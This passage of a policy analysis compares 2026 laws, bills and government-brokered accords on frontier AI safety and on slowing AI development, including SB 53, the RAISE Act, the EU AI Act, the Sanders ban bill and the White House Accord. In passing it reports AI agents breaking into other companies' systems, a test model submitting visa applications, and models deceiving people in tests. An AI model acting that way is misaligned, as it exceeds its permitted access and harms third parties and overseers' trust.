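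Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao go further. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks to use "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They are right to separate the talks from the exemption, because companies can discuss much about safety without one. But "ruse" is too strong if it means the legal problem is invented. The 1978 engineers' case is a serious obstacle to any pact that defends a slowdown on safety grounds, and subscribers sued within a week of the endorsements.

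On 15 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He feared that regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

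Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a company could in good faith ask for both a binding rule and permission to coordinate until Congress passed one. He may be more open to guidance than to an exemption, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024.

The Justice Department had been cautious before the September calls. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms* reports that an earlier chief, Gail Slater, had rejected the idea of a national security exemption for AI companies. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies as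 seeking a "broad exemption", which differs from the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from independent antitrust specialists in November. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance or a business review letter would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another wanted regulation instead, because the developers' own incentives would not keep the public safe. The answers are a useful sample of expert opinion, but the Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and published no count.

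The middle course still depends on the government, because the Justice Department would have to write the letter and the president would have to start the process for a supervised agreement. An administration that regards the companies' request as "moat-digging" has little reason to do either.

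## What laws and bills require

California, New York, the European Union and China have binding rules on advanced AI that require companies to assess dangers, disclose their precautions and report accidents. None of them has passed a law that makes every frontier AI company slow down, though such a law would avoid the antitrust problem.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act | China: generative AI measures |
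|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Providers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates; no revenue threshold | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Main duties | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use | Similar, plus registration with a state office | Testing, reducing risks, security | Security assessment and registration before launch |
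| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Promptly, for illegal content |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
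| Enforcement begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 15 August 2023 |
| Limit on the speed of development | None | None | None, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn | None, but registration can delay a launch |

### California: the company's own rules become binding

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers all the computing that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of a word). A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would just exceed the threshold.

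California requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and how they protect their models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also cover the risk from models that only their own staff use, and normally send a summary of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The state does not set the thresholds or require developers to get its approval for a model.

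SB 53 therefore does little to limit what companies may build, but it is more useful for holding them to their promises. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, it would violate state law by using a new model for capability research on the tenth day. It could still shorten the wait, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

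A company that drafts its own obligations can leave itself room for interpretation, and a dispute over such wording arose within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

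The incident rules are also narrow. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into other companies in July, so OpenAI's duty to report would have depended mainly on whether the agents had deceived it in that way. OpenAI has since asked for a broader rule. Lehane wants companies to notify victims promptly in writing when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security and reaches protected systems or confidential information.

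The revenue threshold leaves another gap. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence set out to release no product before superintelligence. If a company like that trained a very powerful model, California would require little more of it than incident reports and whistleblower protections, because it would have no large revenue and no release to report on.

### New York and Illinois

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the law the state will enforce. The original RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases, cut the penalties and brought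 most of the duties into line with California's.

New York's law still differs from California's in some useful ways. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The office can also issue regulations, which could let New York update its requirements without another bill. But the law no longer includes the provision that was most likely to delay a model.

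Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI supported all three laws. Their support made the laws easier to pass but also suggests that neither company expected the laws to interfere much with its plans.

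### The European Union

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on companies that develop general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class automatically when its training reaches 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add models trained with less computation if it considers them as capable. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may be able to ask questions about a large training run before it ends.

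Companies can show compliance by following the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A signatory promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks to be acceptable. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to slowing or stopping development, but the company makes the judgement itself, using criteria from its own framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

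The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company. OpenAI's July incident would fit the cybersecurity category much more easily than it fits California's definitions.

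If a company's precautions fall short, the Commission can evaluate the model and then require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No state attorney general has a comparable power under the American laws. The Commission can also impose far larger fines, such as €1.5 billion on a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not its duties for the most capable models.

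The act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous model from European customers, but would find it much harder to stop its developer from using that model to build the next one.

### China

China's rules control which AI services reach the public. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a service that could influence public opinion. Officials check, among other things, whether the service produces politically forbidden content. A failed assessment can delay a launch, and the government can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

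But the measures do not apply to companies that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a more capable model, or use one in its own research, as fast as its computing power allows. The argument that American companies would be slowing down alone is correct about the law, since China has no limit on pace. The claim that China would never accept one is less convincing, because China already makes companies seek approval before a launch and could extend that requirement to training.

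### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei gave an early outline of a federal law that would go well beyond anything now in force. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details.

| Principle | What Amodei wants | The closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or begins using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | California's summaries of risk from internal use |
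| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by a government agency or licensed organisations, with government power to block a model | The European Commission's power to evaluate and withdraw a model |
| Embedded evaluators | "Roughly employee-like access" at every frontier AI company | None |
| Speed limits | A rule to prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period | None |
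| Pacing | A law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry | None |

With the power to block, the government could now stop "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as sales if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This fills the gap that his June proposal left over a model's use inside the company, and it means the power could slow development itself.

Amodei is wary of giving officials that much discretion. He wants a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A more thorough process will take longer to stop a training run, so a law would probably also need to allow quick temporary orders in emergencies, with a full hearing afterwards.

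The fifth principle, a wish to moderate the rate of progress, is the least developed. A legislature could turn the fourth into a rule by choosing a number of days and defining which models have to wait, but for the fifth it would need a measure of progress and a limit. Limits based on loss or computing power are the obvious candidates, and people at the companies already disagree about both.

Amodei wants all this to supplement ordinary liability for harm. He wrote that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them in court. He also thinks liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both points. This position is more demanding than Sacks's or Zuckerberg's reliance on liability, and it would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits even when it complies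 with the legislation. A company that only wanted protection from its critics would ask for compliance to count as a defence.

Amodei answered the objection that regulation would let China catch up by arguing that the United States could regulate its own companies and hold China back at the same time. He proposed keeping Chinese companies from renting American data centres remotely and making models harder to steal or copy, in addition to the export controls he had long wanted. These measures might widen the American lead and so allow more time to pace development, but they might also make it harder to persuade China to join a slowdown.

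### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI also wants national rules, but its proposals would slow development only when a company cannot meet a safety standard, unlike Amodei's waiting period. In September, Lehane asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Governments would also agree on how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and on "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping.

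Lehane wants the duties to depend on what a model can do and to cover only the "handful" of well-resourced companies with the most capable systems. Startups and most developers of open models, which anyone can download, would be exempt. That would keep costs down, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training it. A rule about whether training may start therefore has to rely on something the company can measure beforehand, such as computing power.

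OpenAI would give much of the technical work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for a stronger CAISI that would work with similar bodies abroad, so that one country's regulators could rely on another's tests. The company also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn broad international standards into criteria that an outside assessor can check. This work is slow, but a law that requires a company to be "safe" is hard to enforce until such criteria exist.

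OpenAI says it will support state laws until Congress acts, hoping that the states converge on common safeguards and Congress then adopts them nationally. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". In September he endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and awaited the governor's decision. Two of them concerned outside scrutiny. SB 813 would create a process for recognising qualified assessors of AI risk, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Neither would slow development directly, but both would help prevent companies from choosing friendly auditors.

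### The Sanders bill: a pause and a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want Congress to stop the most advanced AI work altogether. They unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, 11 days after the leaders of four AI companies endorsed pacing. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several current employees of AI companies backed the bill.

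The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement is less strict because it would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied.

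A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

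The definition covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Unlike the usual definitions of superintelligence, it might include systems that only match people at many things, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale do that.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans. Some current models have deceived people in tests. If courts read the bill literally, the ban would cover much more than future superintelligence, and Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI would be harder to rely on. Sanders and Casar could fix this by specifying a capability threshold and the tests for it, though companies would then have a reason to make their systems score just below the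 threshold, even if the systems were more capable than that.

The department has no deadline to finish its rules, so the pause could last for years if Congress underfunded the department or companies sued. People who think alignment is far from solved may see this as an advantage. It would still be an odd way to set the length of a pause, which would depend on how quickly officials worked rather than on what researchers had learned.

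Casar rejected letting companies set their own risk tolerance, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Some critics objected to a mandatory pause in the United States before an international agreement. The bill makes such agreements a goal of American policy, but the domestic pause does not depend on them. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

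Sanders had proposed a less direct restraint in March. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Data centre construction is easier to detect than secret model training. But companies could continue training in existing data centres or build new ones abroad, and the moratorium would also limit computing for hospitals and other ordinary customers.

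### The main rival bills

The most developed of the bipartisan bills in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The duties would go further than California's law by making outside audits compulsory, but they would not set a speed for development.

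Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, with no licence or common standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

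Blocking a model would be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order it, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind the July petition, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

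Anthropic had reasons to want a court involved. The government had already made it suspend two models, and officials could use a vague power to block releases to punish companies they disliked. Court review is a sensible protection against that. But the draft put nearly all the burden on the government, which would be trying to prevent a disaster, and a judge can protect a company from an arbitrary order without deciding the technical questions from scratch.

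Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better security rules and provisions on containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise it. Amodei's November principles are much tougher. They include licensed testers and don't mention court approval for each order. Whether Anthropic's lobbyists now push for those principles will be better evidence of the company's position than either document.

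#### After the midterm elections

None of these bills had become law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both houses, and their Senate leaders have called AI a top priority. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published the outline of a broad AI safety bill (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

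President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate but the administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction". In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto threat, which he expects to push Congress towards lighter rules.

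By that measure, audits and incident reports have a reasonable chance, and a pause or a permanent ban has very little. The chances of a speed limit are harder to judge. Trump has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, so he is unlikely to sign a bill presented as a slowdown. A short wait before companies use new models in their own research might gain support more easily if it were presented as a security measure.

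### Federal preemption of state law

Preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is the most contentious part of the negotiations in Congress because the only U.S. laws written specifically for frontier AI are state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Amodei had opposed the ban because it offered no federal rules in exchange.

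The White House continued to press for preemption. In its March 2026 framework, it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and argued that states should not regulate it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection. There is a good argument for preemption, since a model trained in California is sold everywhere, and 50 different sets of tests would waste time that engineers could spend on safety. But California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so conflicts between state laws are mostly hypothetical so far.

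The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a compromise draft that Obernolte and Trahan offered in June. The draft combined federal duties with a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the language could displace all three state frontier laws. LawAI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should narrow the preemption and somewhat strengthen the federal powers before passing it.

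If Congress set weak duties and barred the states from adding to them for three years, a new danger could appear in that time and only Congress could respond. Anthropic's leaked draft would have gone further, since it was meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

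Amodei took nearly the opposite position six weeks later. He wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would let federal law preempt state law only on subjects that the federal law already covers. He objects less to overriding state rules on matters such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI content, where a mistake would do less harm.

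A federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further suits pacing better than one that bars stricter state rules. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so that state alone could impose a waiting period on much of American frontier AI development. The companies might move, or challenge the law in court as a burden on interstate commerce. Still, the possibility of a state waiting period gives Congress a reason to act, and a broad preemption clause would remove that reason.

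### The case against binding rules

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still doubt that legislation can help, and Amodei once shared much of this view. In his June essay, he recalled two old problems with regulation. Regulators often lack the information to regulate a complicated industry well, and the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until the technology is difficult to control. Because of these problems, Anthropic at first asked only for transparency.

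#### Legislatures are slow

Amodei wrote that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Europe's experience supports his point. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission could not fine providers of these models until more than five years after the proposal.

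The usual way to keep such rules current is to let an agency fill in the details. Legislators would decide once that dangerous models need approval or a waiting period, and the agency would adjust the tests and the length of the wait as AI changed. Aviation regulators already update technical standards without a new statute each time. Anthropic's draft had no such mechanism, and critics attacked it for that. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, who says that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

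Delegating to an agency solves only part of the problem. A legislature still has to pass the first law, and the agency needs technical staff, whom AI companies can pay far more. These obstacles are a better reason to start early than to give up, because a legislature that needs two years to respond to a danger should start before everyone agrees that the danger has arrived.

#### Thresholds go out of date

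Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 could be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, well below California's threshold, and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, only just above Europe's. The newer models would be no less dangerous, but a fixed threshold could stop covering them. It could also start covering ordinary models as they use more computing.

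The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation and can designate a smaller model that has comparable abilities. California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

A rule that used both computing power and test results would not go out of date as easily. Computing power could decide which companies must notify the regulator before training, and tests during and after training could decide which models face stricter limits. This would cost more to run, and companies and regulators would argue about the tests, but it would be better than treating a model as safe because its developer had trained it efficiently.

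#### Rules favour large companies

Audits, lawyers and safety reports cost roughly the same whether a company is large or small, so they take a bigger share of a small company's income. Large companies may therefore welcome regulation that keeps competitors out, which Sacks suspected in September. This has happened in other industries, and the suspicion is reasonable here because OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the state laws.

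The state laws exempt smaller companies from most duties, and the FRONTIER Act would scale its requirements to the size of the developer. Scott Franklin, the Republican who introduced it with Obernolte, described its targets as "only" the handful of companies at the frontier. Such exemptions protect competition, but they also let a small, well-funded company build something dangerous with little oversight. Computing costs indicate danger better than revenue does, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run can afford an audit.

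Rules on pace might even help challengers, depending on their wording. A waiting period that applied only to models beyond the existing frontier would delay the leaders while the others caught up. But if a company had to wait whenever its new model was much better than its own previous one, a challenger making a large jump would face the same delay as the leader, even if its model was still behind. To slow the frontier without protecting the leaders, a legislature would have to measure each model against the best in the industry, so the regulator would need to know how capable the leaders' unreleased models were.

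## Promises arranged by governments, at home and between countries

A government can get promises from AI companies without passing a law. It can bring rivals together, agree a text with them and announce that they have signed it. Unlike a company's own pledge, such a promise is arranged by officials, but no law requires anyone to keep it. President Trump, whose veto threatens every AI bill in Congress, did this on 29 September 2026, when the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

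A promise arranged by a government has some advantages over a pledge that one company makes alone. Rivals promise the same thing on the same day, so no company has to go first, and officials can set dates and follow up on them. But a new administration can quickly lose interest. President Biden secured voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023 and built an executive order on them, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The companies' commitments were separate from the order, but the officials who had asked for them had left office.

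The British and South Korean governments arranged a stronger promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, which weakened the promise considerably, but it was still a promise to stop, which neither of the main agreements of autumn 2026 includes.

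### The White House Accord

The accord's title is misleading. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", and Trump ordered federal agencies to do the same on the day of the signing. The accord therefore covers the models companies are training and selling today, and it mentions no special rule for systems far beyond human ability.

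Trump signed alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected a coordinated slowdown days earlier, but they could sign because the text contains nothing about speed. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's.

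The rest of the text consists mostly of four "layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What each company promised | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that models do not break into other systems | How bad a result has to be before work stops |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule the people running a project |
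| External auditor or evaluator | To obtain an independent assessment of whether the controls work | Who chooses the auditor, and what it may see and publish |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | What the public learns |

The first layer is better for covering training, which means it applies to incidents like OpenAI's in July. The controls must also address threats from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

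The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with lax controls could pass if they worked as designed. METR applied a harder test in its reviews of Anthropic, assessing whether the company's reasoning about risk was sound. The clause means more change for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX than for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already admit outside evaluators and may need to change little.

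The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The meetings give rivals a place to talk, but White House approval would not protect them from antitrust claims if they agreed on a common pace. Andrew Ferguson, who was very suspicious of an exemption in September as chairman of the FTC, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, so the companies will presumably be careful about what they discuss in front of him.

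#### The deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

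These deadlines are easy to meet. A company could be on time just by hiring an auditor on 31 December, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The standards due in January are "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, six companies could comply with six different standards, and an outsider would have trouble telling which were too low.

#### What happens to a company that fails

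The accord provides no penalty, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks was more satisfied, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

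The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, has used tougher language. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks chairs. Emil Michael, a defence official and vice chair, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks.

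The 15 October meeting also began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last deadline, so officials will know which companies were late when they decide what to do next. That gives the companies a better reason to comply than moral duty does.

The government also has powers that don't depend on the accord. It had already made Anthropic suspend two models under export controls, and a company that annoyed the White House might fear something similar. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would take a legal risk, though one that hired a lenient auditor probably would not. Fear of displeasing officials may well make companies comply, but officials can use that fear against a company that has missed a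 safety deadline or one that has merely criticised them, and they don't have to give their reason.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House signing, French President Emmanuel Macron arranged a promise by governments as well as companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories of 9 November, including six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil-society groups. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows that by the next day Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

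*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Bessent took part in the discussions but did not commit his government. SpaceX did not sign either, so only two of the four companies whose leaders had endorsed pacing in September signed.

In the promise most relevant to a slowdown, developers committed to mechanisms that can stop the models they control, "including during training and internal use", for example through pauses. A company needs such a mechanism to pause quickly, and the promise is also useful because it covers models the public never sees. But the signatories did not agree on what should make a company use the mechanism.

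The promise on outside testing is looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with their "existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little testing now could therefore keep the promise without allowing more. The White House Accord is firmer because it requires an auditor or evaluator.

The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, at every stage of a model's life. Few such standards exist for frontier models, so the companies have to do little to comply today. But if France, Britain and Japan agreed on demanding standards, the companies would already have promised to follow them.

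The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories promised to share information about serious incidents. On a joint alert system, they committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The published copies differ in which areas they list as needing immediate results. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's copy also include verification, which a slowdown would need most but which nobody has the job of providing.

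CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The complaint is fair, because the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and no timetable. Companies accepted more in the Seoul commitments, an earlier set of promises arranged by governments.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies at signing | 16, one of them Chinese | Six, all American | Ten, none of them Chinese |
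| When a company must stop | When it can't keep risks below its own thresholds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dates | Safety frameworks due by February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

### How much time a lead can buy

China is not part of either 2026 agreement, so any slowdown would be subject to the limit Amodei describes, that democracies acting alone can slow down by no more than their lead.

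Suppose American companies are 8 months ahead of Chinese ones and cut their speed in half, while the Chinese companies carry on as before. After 16 months, the Americans have made 8 months' worth of progress and the Chinese 16, so the lead is gone. The Americans are then 8 months behind where they would otherwise have been, so the slowdown has gained only 8 months.

The result is the same at any reduced speed. If the leader has a lead of *L* months and slows to a fraction *s* of full speed, a rival at full speed catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months, by which time the slowdown has delayed the leader by *L* months.

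| American speed | Rival catches up after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 32 months | 8 months |
| Half | 16 months | 8 months |
| A quarter | 10.7 months | 8 months |
| Complete stop | 8 months | 8 months |

The speed therefore determines how long the lead lasts but not how much delay it allows. Speed still matters if danger is close. Suppose AI is 4 months of full-speed progress from a dangerous level. At half speed, American companies would reach that level in 8 months, a delay of only 4 months, with half of their lead unused. To use the full 8-month lead, they would have to slow to a third of full speed.

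The calculation assumes that the Chinese companies' speed doesn't depend on what the Americans do, which is doubtful. Some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, so they might slow down too if those models improved more slowly. If Chinese development fell to three-quarters of its old speed when American development halved, the lead would last 32 months and the slowdown would gain 16 months. But Chinese companies might instead speed up to close the gap. If they went a quarter faster, with more chips or stolen research, the lead would last less than 11 months and the slowdown would gain about 5. The risk of this is the best argument for Amodei's insistence on export controls and better security alongside a slowdown.

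The table also assumes steady progress. If AI is speeding up AI research, a company that slows down loses some of the research help its next model would have given, so a rival at full speed might close the gap sooner than the table suggests.

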